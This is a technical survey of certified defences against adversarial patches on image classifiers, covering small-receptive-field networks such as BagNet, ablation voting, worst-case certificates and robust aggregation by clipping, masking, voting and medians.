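# Secure feature aggregation against adversarial patches: clipping, masking and majority voting compared

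## How a small patch changes a prediction, and how small receptive fields contain it

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker changes, leaving the rest of the image alone, so that an image classifier returns the wrong label. The classifier is a neural network that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as the thousand categories of ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs. In older adversarial examples, the attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A patch is visible, but an attacker can print it and stick it on an object. In one family of defences, a network processes the image in small pieces, so that a patch can corrupt only a few of the results. A rule that tolerates a few corrupted results, called secure aggregation, then combines them.

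*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack. They optimised a single patch over many images, at random positions, scales and rotations, to make a chosen label as probable as possible whatever else the picture contained. In their demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

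A patch can change a prediction even if it is small and does not touch the main object. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) attacked the network Inception v3 with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, which covered about 2% of each 299 by 299 image. They trained the patches to work on any image, kept the pixel values within the normal range, and placed them in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. The network stopped giving the original label in 78.9% of attempts and gave the attacker's chosen label in 74.1%. Patches remain a problem for newer networks. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) proposes a defence against several patches at once for vision transformers, a newer type of network, and *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends guarantees against patches to classifiers that give one image several labels.

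### The threat model

A guarantee means little until one knows what the attacker may do. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, use the threat model that most of this literature shares. The attacker controls one contiguous region, may put it anywhere, including on top of the object, and may fill it with any pixel values. The defender knows only an upper bound on its size. The attacker knows everything: the architecture, the weights and the defence itself. In symbols, the attacker turns an image $x$ into

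$$x' = (1 - p) \odot x + p \odot x''$$

where $p$ is a grid of zeros and ones that marks the patch, $x''$ is whatever content the attacker likes, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. The defence has to return the right label in spite of the patch, which is harder than raising an alarm.

Most work assumes that the patch is a square. A guarantee for a square also covers every shape that fits inside it, because the attacker may change only part of the square. This assumption does not cover two separate patches. The attacker can place the patch anywhere in the image, so the guarantee must hold for every position and for every possible content at each. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions on an image of 224 by 224.

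### From broken defences to certificates

The first defences tried to find the patch and remove its effect. Digital watermarking, a method by Jamie Hayes, masks dense regions of pixels to which the classifier's loss is unusually sensitive. Local gradient smoothing, by Muzammal Naseer and colleagues, dampens regions where neighbouring pixel values change abruptly, as they tend to inside a patch.

Both defences did well against attackers who ignored them. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) roughly reproduced those results, then let the attacker account for the cleaning step while optimising the patch. For a 42-pixel square on ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell from 78% to 14% with smoothing and from 56% to 13% with watermarking. The experiment allowed patches only in the corners, so this attacker was more restricted than the one described above.

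Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the best attack, and the gap between them is unknown. A certificate is a check on a clean, labelled image which proves that no patch in the threat model changes the correct prediction. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defines the two numbers that papers on certified defences report. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy, which Xiang and colleagues call provable robust accuracy, is the share that the model both classifies correctly and certifies, so it is a lower bound on accuracy under the best attack in the threat model. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and certifies 500 of those, its clean accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy is 50%. A successful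 patch may exist for some of the other 300 correctly classified images, and for others the check may be too crude to prove that none does.

Chiang and colleagues also built the first certificate against patches, using interval bound propagation. For each possible position of the patch, the method assigns every pixel inside the patch the interval from 0 to 1, the full range of brightness, and every pixel outside it its known value. It then propagates these intervals through the network layer by layer. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $\rho$, a linear step with weights $A$ and offset $b$ gives outputs with midpoints $A\mu + b$ and half-widths $|A|\rho$. The image is certified if, for every position of the patch, the lowest score the true class could have is above the highest score any other class could have.

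The arithmetic is sound but loose, because it lets every unit in a layer take its worst value at the same time, even if no single patch could cause that. Training therefore has to keep the intervals narrow, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 images in ten classes, the best model of Chiang and colleagues reached 30.3% certified and 47.8% clean accuracy against a 5 by 5 patch, although they put the clean accuracy of the same architecture at around 89%. The method also needs a separate pass through the network for each patch position, so the computation grows quickly. A 5 by 5 patch has 784 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, while a 42 by 42 patch on a 299-pixel image has 66,564. Chiang and colleagues thought the method "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

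Defences based on interval bounds try to track the patch's influence as it spreads through the network, whereas later defences stop it from spreading.

### The feature map and the classification head

A convolutional network applies layers of small sliding filters to an image to produce a feature map, a coarse grid in which each location holds a vector computed from part of the image. This vector is called a local feature. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid. The classification head, the part of the network after the grid, usually averages the local features into one vector and applies a linear layer to get one score, or logit, per class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

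The head can do these two steps in the other order without changing the result. Write $u_1, \dots, u_n$ for the local features, $A$ for the weights of the final layer and $b$ for its offset. Then

$$A\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\right) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(A u_i + b\right)$$

because a linear map of an average is the average of the linear maps. On the left, the network averages and then classifies. On the right, it classifies each location by itself, which gives that location's local logits $A u_i + b$, and then averages those into the global logits.

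The prediction is the same, but the right-hand side shows how much each location contributes to each class. This contribution is the location's class evidence, which can be a logit, as here, a confidence between 0 and 1, or a vote for one class. The defences all keep the network's local evidence and replace the average on the right-hand side with a more robust aggregation.

### What a 3% patch does to ResNet-50

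Xiang and colleagues used the local logits to find out why small patches work so well. They attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with a patch covering 3% of the pixels, on 5,000 random ImageNet validation images and on the validation sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each image they tried five random patch positions, optimised the patch for 500 steps at each, and kept the best result. Then they looked at the label each location would have given on its own.

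| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean images | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions, attacked images | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Images misclassified under attack | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

The last row includes images that the network misclassifies even without a patch, about a quarter of them on ImageNet. Even allowing for these, the network classifies almost no images correctly under attack, although the attacker tried only five of the thousands of possible patch positions.

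A patch covering 3% of the pixels makes an additional 24.5% of local predictions wrong on ImageNet, and around 40% on the other two datasets. It affects so many because each local feature has a receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it. In ResNet-50, receptive fields are so large that a patch placed anywhere falls inside most of them.

But the number of wrong locations cannot fully explain why a patch changes the prediction. On clean ImageNet images, most local predictions are already wrong, yet the network labels 76.1% of images correctly. Presumably the errors are scattered over the thousand classes, so the true class still has the highest average. Under attack, the errors favor the same class and are much stronger. Xiang and colleagues plotted the local logits above 20 on attacked images and found extremely large values for the attacker's class.

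Averaging does not protect against an extreme value at one location. If each of 49 locations favours the true class over a rival by 2 points, the total lead is 98. An attacker who controls one location can change the prediction by making that location favour the rival by 97 points, because the other 48 favour the true class by only 96 in total. The fixed range of pixel values limits what one location can produce, but nothing in ordinary training keeps that limit low.

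Brown and colleagues suspected that a patch works by being much more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues doubted this because, when they computed which pixel changes would correct a misclassified image, the changes often fell outside the patch and in some cases hardly involved it. The two findings can be reconciled. A gradient shows which pixels would most quickly undo the error, whereas the local logits show where the evidence for the wrong class came from, which is what matters for a rule that adds up evidence.

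A small patch can change the prediction because too many locations depend on it and because averaging does not limit how much any one location can contribute. Smaller receptive fields reduce the number of locations that depend on the patch.

### Receptive fields and the corrupted window

The size of a receptive field follows from the layers beneath it. Each layer has a kernel width, the number of neighbouring inputs that one output combines, and a stride, the step by which the kernel moves. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule. For a chain of $L$ layers with kernel widths $f_l$ and strides $s_l$, the receptive field has width

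$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (f_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

Two layers with kernels of width 3 and stride 1 give a receptive field 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels wide. If the first layer has stride 2, the second layer's contribution doubles and the total is 7. A kernel of width 1 adds nothing, so replacing some of the wide kernels with kernels of width 1 shrinks the receptive field without reducing the network's depth.

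For ResNet-50, the software library *receptive field* lists a receptive field of 483 pixels, a total stride of 32 and padding of 239 pixels (the blank border that the layers add around the image). With these values, the first of the seven locations along one side of a 224-pixel image covers pixels −239 to 243, and the last covers −47 to 435. All seven receptive fields span the entire image, so in principle a patch at any position can influence all 49 locations.

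In practice, the pixels in a receptive field influence the output unevenly, which is why the attack in the case study did not overturn every local prediction. Pixels near the centre reach the output along many more paths than pixels at the edge. With two layers of width 3, the five input pixels enter the calculation 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 times, and the imbalance grows exponentially with depth. But pixels at the edge still have some influence, so a proof can treat a location as clean only if the patch lies entirely outside its receptive field.

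BagNet, the network that made this practical, came from research on interpretability. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) wanted a classifier whose decisions they could trace to particular parts of the image. They built BagNet by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 kernels with 1 by 1 kernels, so that each local feature depends on a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The final layer turns each feature into class evidence, which the network averages over the image regardless of position. An image of five unconnected wheels would therefore score higher for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

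With 17-pixel squares, such a network had the correct ImageNet class among its top five predictions for 80.5% of images, about the level of AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. With 33-pixel squares, the figure was 87.6%. The network is less accurate than a modern one, but its results show that a classifier can be useful without taking in the whole object at once.

How many locations can a patch reach in such a network? Consider one dimension first. Let the patch be $p$ pixels wide, the receptive field $r$ pixels wide, and let neighbouring receptive fields start $s$ pixels apart. The field that starts at pixel $t$ covers $t$ to $t + r - 1$. If the patch starts at pixel $a$, it covers $a$ to $a + p - 1$. The two overlap exactly when

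$$a - r + 1 \;\le\; t \;\le\; a + p - 1 .$$

That range contains $p + r - 1$ whole numbers. Receptive fields start only at every $s$-th pixel, so at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

of them can start inside it, where the brackets mean rounding up. In two dimensions the same holds for rows and columns, and the corrupted locations lie in a window of $w$ by $w$. The largest number of locations that the patch can influence, the corruption bound $k$, is therefore $w^2$.

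BagNet-17 has a stride of 8 and computes 26 by 26 locations from a 224-pixel image. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the area, the formula gives (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6. The patch can touch at most 6 by 6 = 36 of the 676 locations, or about 5%. The same arithmetic for the other versions, and for ResNet-50, shows how much depends on the receptive field:

| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | Locations | Largest corrupted window | Share of locations |
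|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 27 × 27 | 5 × 5 | 3.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 26 × 26 | 6 × 6 | 5.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 24 × 24 | 8 × 8 | 11.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 7 × 7 | the whole map | 100% |

Shrinking the receptive field also lowers clean accuracy, because each location covers less of the object. Small images are harder for the same reason. Xiang and colleagues found that BagNet did poorly on CIFAR-10 at its original size, so they enlarged the images from 32 to 192 pixels, which gives 22 by 22 locations. This also enlarges a 5 by 5 patch to 30 by 30, which can affect a 6 by 6 window of locations, or 7.4% of the map.

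Outside the window, the local features under attack exactly equal the clean ones, whatever the patch contains, because none of its pixels enter their calculation. This makes the bound exact, which matters for proofs. A defender who overestimates the patch size is still safe, since a smaller patch fits inside a larger one. The 36 corrupted locations are also contiguous, so the attacker can choose where the window falls but cannot scatter them over the map. Only some aggregation rules use this contiguity.

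### Classifying ablations one by one

Levine and Feizi confine a patch in another way, without a special network. They make many copies of the image, called ablations, each of which keeps only a small square block or a narrow vertical band of pixels. A special "no data" value, distinct from every real colour, replaces the rest. An ordinary network trained on ablated images classifies each copy separately, and each result has the same role as the result at one location in a BagNet.

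We can count the corrupted copies as before, with one copy for each possible starting pixel. In Levine and Feizi's notation, the patch measures $m$ by $m$ pixels and $s$ is the width of the retained block or band (not a stride). A band starting at column $t$ overlaps a patch starting at column $i$ only if $t$ is in the range from $i - s + 1$ to $i + m - 1$, so the patch affects $m + s - 1$ bands. For blocks, the condition must hold in both directions, so the patch affects $(m + s - 1)^2$ blocks. Blocks and bands that would run over the edge wrap round to the other side, so these counts are the same wherever the patch is.

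The idea grew out of a defence against attackers who may change a few pixels anywhere in the image. That defence classifies random sets of pixels, and it does badly against patches because it ignores the fact that a patch's pixels are all in one place. Levine and Feizi give the example of an 8 by 8 image, a 3 by 3 patch, and a classifier that may look at four pixels. If it picks the four at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the patch is 46%. If it takes them as a 2 by 2 block, the chance is 16/64, or 25%. There are also few enough blocks and bands to try them all. One can choose 45 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit in about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways, so the older method had to sample, and its guarantees held only with high probability. A CIFAR-10 image has just 32 bands, so the newer method can classify every one and its guarantee holds with certainty.

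On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used bands 25 pixels wide against a 42 by 42 pixel patch. In images 299 pixels wide, the patch can affect 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 of the 299 bands, or about 22%. A patch of nearly the same relative size affects only 5% of BagNet-17's locations. But each band gives a stronger individual prediction because it covers over 8% of the image, compared with about 0.6% for a BagNet-17 location.

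The two constructions differ most in running time. A BagNet computes all its local features in a single pass, because neighbouring squares share most of their calculations. The ablation method runs a full network once for every copy of the image. On the same hardware, Xiang and colleagues measured 387.9 milliseconds per ImageNet image for ablation with 25-pixel bands, 12.1 for BagNet-17 and 11.8 for a plain ResNet-50. Levine and Feizi's own evaluation took 2.49 seconds of GPU time per image, though on different hardware and with different code. Blocks are slower than bands because their number grows with the area of the image rather than its width. In Levine and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10, blocks took about 28 times as long as bands.

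BagNet's speed is less certain than the 12.1-millisecond figure suggests. Brendel and Bethge measured 155 images per second, against 570 for ResNet-50, and attributed the difference to the finer grid that BagNet keeps through its layers. They ran batches of 64 images, which are large enough for the extra arithmetic to slow the network. The slowdown is probably much smaller when images are processed one at a time, because fixed overheads then take up more of the total time. At worst, a BagNet takes a few times as long as an ordinary network, while ablation by bands takes more than thirty times as long.

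Neither construction is a defence by itself. Suppose BagNet-17 averages its local logits as usual, and the 640 locations outside the window each put the true class 1 point ahead of a rival. The attacker can then change the prediction by putting the rival about 18 points ahead at each of the 36 locations inside. This is plausible, since Xiang and colleagues found malicious logits above 20 in ResNet-50, though a BagNet's logits may be on a different scale. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) accordingly names two principles behind provably robust classifiers of this type: small receptive fields, and a classification head that aggregates securely by clipping, masking or majority voting.

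## What makes an aggregation rule secure

In a network with small receptive fields, a patch can change the class evidence only inside one window of the feature map. The classification head combines the whole map into one prediction, and the location of the corrupted window is unknown. An aggregation rule is secure if one can prove, image by image, that the prediction stays the same wherever that window lies and whatever it contains.

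### The definition, and why a mean fails it

Write $z_{i,c}$ for the evidence that location $i$ gives to class $c$, and $\mathcal{R}$ for the collection of all sets of locations that one patch can influence. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, $\mathcal{R}$ consists of the 441 windows of 6 by 6 locations that fit on the map, which together cover all 37,249 positions of the patch. An aggregation rule $G$ is secure on a clean map $z$ with true class $y$ if

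$$G(z') = y \quad \text{for every } R \in \mathcal{R} \text{ and every } z' \text{ with } z'_i = z_i \text{ for all } i \notin R .$$

Inside $R$, the map $z'$ may take any values that the last layer can output. Every patch produces one of these maps, so the test doesn't require a search over patches. The definition also includes many maps that no patch could produce, so an image can fail the test and still be safe.

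A rule that always returned the same class would be immune to patches but useless. Any other rule fails on some maps, because altering one window changes the label. If a rule labels one map A and another B, then changing the first map into the second, one window at a time, must change the label at some step. Security therefore depends on both the rule and the image. A useful rule needs a check that proves it secure on individual images, and a good share of images has to pass.

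If the evidence has no upper limit, a plain mean fails on every image, because one extreme value can outweigh all the other locations together. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, and squaring gives distant values disproportionate weight. *ProTransformer* (2024) uses this to explain why a few manipulated inputs can dominate a transformer's attention layers, which also output weighted averages. According to *Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, universal patches, which work on any image, usually produce such extreme values in popular convolutional networks, in the form of feature vectors with a very large norm, or length.

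When the values in a sum or mean come from a fixed range, no location can shift the total by more than the width of that range. Most of the certificates below are for sums of this kind.

### Recovery, detection and surviving known attacks

Security in this sense guarantees the right label. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) calls this certified recovery and distinguishes it from certified detection, a weaker guarantee under which a patch may change the label as long as the defence raises an alert.

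PatchGuard++, a detection method by Xiang and colleagues, deletes each possible window of the feature map in turn and classifies what remains. It raises an alert if any of these predictions is confident and differs from the prediction on the full map. The certificate requires all of these predictions to be confident and correct on the clean image. Under attack, one of the deleted windows contains all the corrupted locations, so what remains is identical to the clean map outside that window and gives the true class. If the full map gives any other class, the method raises an alert without having to work out which prediction is right.

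For the same reason, detection tends to reduce clean accuracy less than recovery does. For patches covering 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, Xiang and colleagues list 84.6% clean and 57.7% certified accuracy for their best recovery method, compared with 90.6% and 62.1% for a detection method called Minority Reports. The method of Yatsura and colleagues, which labels every pixel of an image, has a detection version and a recovery version. It certified 63% of pixels for detection against a patch covering 1% of the image, but only 46% for recovery against a patch half that size. However, a system that detects a patch still needs a safe way to respond, because an attacker could stop a car that brakes at every alert.

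Surviving known attacks is much weaker evidence than either guarantee, partly because a rule can be hard to attack for reasons unrelated to security. If each location outputs only 0 or 1, small changes to the patch usually change nothing, so gradients don't show an attacker how to improve it. To get around this when attacking their own voting rule, Levine and Feizi optimised the patch against a softened copy that used continuous scores instead of votes, and counted a success only if the real votes then gave a wrong label.

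### The worst-case score map

A security proof has to cover anything an attacker could put in the corrupted window. Metzen and Yatsura (2021) give a short argument that does this for a family of aggregation rules in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*. In their defence, BagCert, a region scorer (a network with small receptive fields) gives each location a score $s_{i,c}$ of 0 or 1 for each class. An aggregation rule $g$ then turns the scores into one total per class, and BagCert predicts the class with the highest total.

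The aggregation rule must be monotone, meaning that raising the scores for a class never lowers that class's total. Each class's total must also depend only on the scores for that class. Sums and medians meet both requirements.

Now take a clean image with true class $y$ and a set $R$ of locations that a patch might corrupt. The worst-case score map keeps every score outside $R$ and replaces the scores inside it with the worst possible ones:

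$$s^{wc}_{i,c} = \begin{cases} s_{i,c} & \text{if } i \notin R \\ 0 & \text{if } i \in R \text{ and } c = y \\ 1 & \text{if } i \in R \text{ and } c \neq y \end{cases}$$

Condition 3.1, in the paper's numbering, is that the true class still wins on this map:

$$g(s^{wc})_y > g(s^{wc})_c \quad \text{for every } c \neq y \text{ and every } R \in \mathcal{R} .$$

To see why this is enough, let $s'$ be the score map under any actual attack on $R$. Its scores for the true class are at least those in the worst-case map, because no score is below 0. Its scores for every other class are at most those in the worst-case map, because no score is above 1. Since $g$ is monotone,

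$$g(s')_y \;\ge\; g(s^{wc})_y \;>\; g(s^{wc})_c \;\ge\; g(s')_c .$$

The true class wins under attack. The same argument works for any other fixed range, with its ends in place of 0 and 1.

The proof depends only on the size of the network's receptive fields and the range of its outputs. The certificate of Chiang and colleagues needed a pass through the network for each patch position, whereas here one pass gives the clean scores and only the last step, which takes little compute, is repeated for each window. However, 0 and 1 are the loosest possible bounds on a corrupted score. Metzen and Yatsura suggest that interval arithmetic could tighten them, though this would require further passes through the network.

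### Counting locations or trying each window

If $g$ simply adds up the scores, Condition 3.1 becomes a matter of arithmetic. Let $\Delta_{i,c} = s_{i,y} - s_{i,c}$ be the lead of the true class over class $c$ at location $i$, which is 1, 0 or −1. In the worst-case map this lead is −1 everywhere in $R$, so the corrupted locations together subtract $|R|$, the number of locations in $R$. The true class stays ahead if its lead over the clean locations is larger than that:

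$$\sum_{i \notin R} \Delta_{i,c} > |R| \quad \text{for every } c \neq y \text{ and every } R \in \mathcal{R} . \qquad \text{(Condition 3.2)}$$

This is a location-aware certificate, because it tries each place where the corrupted window could lie. A simpler check uses only the corruption bound $k$, the size of the largest $R$:

$$\sum_{i} \Delta_{i,c} > 2k \quad \text{for every } c \neq y . \qquad \text{(Condition 3.3)}$$

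This one is count-only. It follows because the locations in $R$ contribute at most $k$ to the clean lead, so removing them leaves a lead of more than $k$ outside the window, which satisfies Condition 3.2.

Levine and Feizi proved the count-only version first, for votes on ablations. A patch can alter at most $k$ votes for each class, so the true class can lose $k$ votes while a rival gains $k$. A lead of more than $2k$ is therefore secure. Their rule gives ties to the class listed first, so a lead of exactly $2k$ is also enough against classes further down the list. For a 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10 and bands 4 pixels wide, $k$ is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 bands. If every band votes and only two classes receive votes, the true class needs more than 24 of the 32 votes, or exactly 24 if it wins ties.

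An example by Xiang and colleagues shows what the count misses. Eleven locations in a row vote correctly (C) or for one wrong class (W):

$$C\;C\;W\;C\;C\;W\;C\;C\;W\;C\;C$$

The attacker can corrupt three neighbouring votes. The true class leads by 8 to 3, which fails the count-only check because Condition 3.3 requires a lead of 6. But any three neighbouring votes include one W, which is already wrong, so corrupting it gains the attacker nothing. The attacker can therefore change only two correct votes, which leaves the true class ahead by 6 to 5, and Condition 3.2 certifies the image.

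Adding the window's own lead to both sides of Condition 3.2 gives a form that is easier to compare with the count:

$$\sum_{i} \Delta_{i,c} > \sum_{i \in R} (1 + \Delta_{i,c}) .$$

A location in the window adds 2 to the right-hand side if it favours the true class, 1 if it is neutral, and 0 if it already favours the rival. In the example, every window gives 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, which is less than 5. Condition 3.3 is equivalent to adding 2 for every location.

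Every image that satisfies Condition 3.3 also satisfies Condition 3.2, but the reverse does not hold, so Condition 3.3 is harder to satisfy. Metzen and Yatsura's paper calls 3.3 "a strictly weaker condition" than 3.2, which can mislead, because in logic a weaker condition is easier to meet. Here "weaker" describes the resulting certificate. Yatsura and Metzen's (2021) slides on the same work state more clearly that Condition 3.2 gives a tighter bound and certifies more cases.

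On CIFAR-10, switching from condition 3.3 to condition 3.2 raised the certified accuracy of the same BagCert models by about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, certified accuracy rose from 18.9% to 22.9%. Clean accuracy cannot change, because both conditions are checks on the same predictions. The worst window tends to lie on the object, which probably limits the gain. If every location in some window favours the true class over its closest rival, the two conditions require exactly the same lead.

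The location-aware check adds almost no computation when the corrupted regions are rectangles. A summed-area table stores, for each location, the sum of all values above and to the left of it, and four entries then give the sum over any rectangle. For irregular regions with many possible positions, Condition 3.3 remains useful because the computation it requires does not depend on the number of positions. It also holds if the attacker can scatter the $k$ corrupted locations over the map. In the example, an attacker who could pick any three votes would change three correct votes to the wrong class and win by 6 to 5.

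### What the certificate assumes

These proofs apply to a mathematical model of the attacker, and in practice the defender does not know the size of the patch. Defenders usually assume a generous size. A voting rule uses the assumed size only to compute the certificate, so overestimating it loses certificates but changes no predictions. A masking rule also uses it to decide how much evidence to delete, so overestimating it can change predictions.

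Xiang and colleagues found that overestimating the patch size reduced accuracy only slightly. On ImageNette, with a mask designed for patches of 1% of the pixels, their BagNet-17 defence had 95.2% clean accuracy and 89.0% certified accuracy against such patches. With a mask designed for 4.5% patches, it had 94.6% clean accuracy and 86.0% certified accuracy against the same 1% patches. Keeping the loss this small required a more careful proof that uses the difference in size between patch and mask. With a mask for 3% patches, the ordinary proof certified 83.0% of images, and the more careful one certified 87.1% against 1% patches. If the patch is larger than the assumed size, the certificate guarantees nothing.

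Certified accuracy depends on a patch's shape as well as its area. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that the certified accuracy of Levine and Feizi's derandomised smoothing against a 24-pixel patch ranges from 0% to 72.7% depending on shape alone. The defender can include every plausible shape in $\mathcal{R}$, but an image is then certified only if the certificate holds for the worst shape. A second patch also invalidates the certificate unless the defender has allowed for it, for instance by doubling $k$ in the count-only check.

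The worst-case map may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a patch can turn every score in the window against the true class. Metzen and Yatsura tested this assumption with 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10. For each image, they used Condition 3.2 to find the window and wrong class that left the true class with the smallest lead, then optimised a patch there for 100 steps. The patch typically turned the scores in the inner part of the window, but scores near the border were much harder to turn. This makes sense, because the receptive field of a border location contains only a small part of the patch.

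The certificate remains sound despite its pessimism, but the pessimism widens the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which can affect the choice of model. Across the BagCert models, accuracy under attack rose with clean accuracy but was less closely related to certified accuracy, and it tended to be higher with slightly larger receptive fields. Metzen and Yatsura attribute this to the border locations, which matter more when the receptive field is large compared with the patch. A designer who goes by certified accuracy alone may therefore pick a smaller receptive field than real attacks would justify. However, the experiment tried only one window and one target class per image, and a stronger attack might narrow the gap by lowering the accuracy under attack.

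Levine and Feizi's attack on column voting, the version that uses vertical bands, was more thorough in one respect, trying 80 random starting patches per image, with 150 steps each, on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under attack stayed above the certified accuracy, which is a lower bound. Such a test can expose a mistake in the proof or the code, because a single successful attack on a certified image would refute the certificate, but it cannot strengthen the proof.

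### Inputs that may already carry a patch

A certificate starts from a clean image and its true label. Researchers have both for a test set, so certified accuracy is well defined there. But a deployed system receives an image that may already carry a patch, and the image's true label is unknown.

When the label $y$ is missing, the system can run the check with its own prediction instead. If the check succeeds, no patch changes that prediction, but as Levine and Feizi warn, the prediction may still be wrong.

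A system can check its prediction without having the clean image, by a symmetry argument that *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) credits to Yatsura and colleagues. If the received image $\hat{x}$ is a patched version of a clean image $x$, then $x$ is also a patched version of $\hat{x}$, because the threat model allows a patch that restores the original pixels. If the check succeeds on $\hat{x}$, no single patch changes its prediction, so restoring the original pixels does not change it either. The prediction on $\hat{x}$ is therefore the same as the prediction on $x$.

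The check must therefore succeed on the patched image, where the attacker has already reduced the lead. In a voting rule with corruption bound $k$, the patch can lower the lead by up to $2k$, and the count-only check requires a remaining lead of more than $2k$. A clean lead above $4k$ therefore guarantees that the check succeeds on every patched version of the image. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, this threshold is 144 out of 676 votes. For Levine and Feizi's bands on CIFAR-10, the threshold is 32, which even a unanimous vote does not exceed because its lead is also 32. Zhou and colleagues call a clean image round-trip certified if the system can certify the image and every patched version of it.

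The argument does not apply to certificates that always fail on patched inputs, which include those of an important group of newer defences. These defences hide parts of the image itself, using a set of masks of which at least one covers the patch wherever it lies. They certify an image if the classifier returns the same label under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker patches a certified image and the unmasked classifier now returns a wrong label. The patched and clean images are identical under the mask that covers the patch, so the classifier returns the original label for that masked image. This differs from the unmasked label, so the check fails, even though the defence may well recover the right label.

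MRCert fixes this by using more masks. To certify an image that already carries a patch, a defence has to allow for a second, hypothetical patch as well as the real one. MRCert first tests whether the label stays the same under every pair of masks and, if so, returns that label. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask that, once applied, gives a label that no further pair of masks changes. This suggests that the mask has covered a patch, so MRCert returns the label found under it. If neither test succeeds, it returns its best guess without a certificate.

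The certificate adds one mask to each test. In the first case, the label must stay the same under every choice of three masks. In the second, it must stay the same under every choice of three masks added to the one that covers the patch. A clean image is round-trip certified if its label stays the same under every choice of four masks.

Zhou and colleagues used clean ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels to compare the method with PatchCURE, a masking defence, and VOT, which votes over ablations.

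| | Patch width (pixels) | Clean accuracy | Certified | Round-trip certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCert | 16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| VOT | 16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| MRCert | 32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| PatchCURE | 32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| VOT | 32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

For patches 32 pixels wide, round-trip certification covers fewer than half of the images that MRCert certifies in the ordinary sense. MRCert also certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE at that size, by 14 points.

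Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 random images with patches and examined those that fooled the undefended classifier. On ImageNet, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of these images with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE returned the right label more often than MRCert over all 500 images (67.6% against 62.4% for the smaller patch), but it could never certify that the label was safe for an image that had fooled the classifier.

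The guarantee holds only if every input is either a clean image or a clean image with one patch no larger than the assumed size. It also ensures only that a certified label matches the defence's prediction on the clean image. If that prediction is wrong, the defence can certify the same wrong label on a patched version. High clean accuracy therefore matters for security, which is why Zhou and colleagues count VOT's ten-point deficit in clean accuracy against it.

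### The median and the trimmed mean

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that remain sensible when some of the data are wrong. Xiang and colleagues proposed using two of its tools, the median and the truncated or trimmed mean, as aggregation rules. Their own masking rule needs an estimate of the patch size, and they hoped that some robust statistical tools would allow a defence without one.

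The median of a class's evidence is the middle value when the values are sorted. Changing $k$ of the $n$ values by any amount moves the median by at most $k$ places in the original order. A 32-pixel patch can change 36 of BagNet-17's 676 values, so the median stays between roughly the 45th and 55th percentiles of the clean values. The prediction is therefore certified if the true class's 45th percentile is above every other class's 55th. The median doesn't require the evidence to have a fixed range, and the patch size is used only in this check.

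Probably few images would pass. If the evidence consists of votes, the median for a class is 1 only when more than half of the locations vote for it. On ImageNet, most locations vote wrongly even on clean images, so all classes would often tie at 0. With continuous scores, the median describes a typical location, which in many photographs is background, so the few locations that identify the object hardly affect the median.

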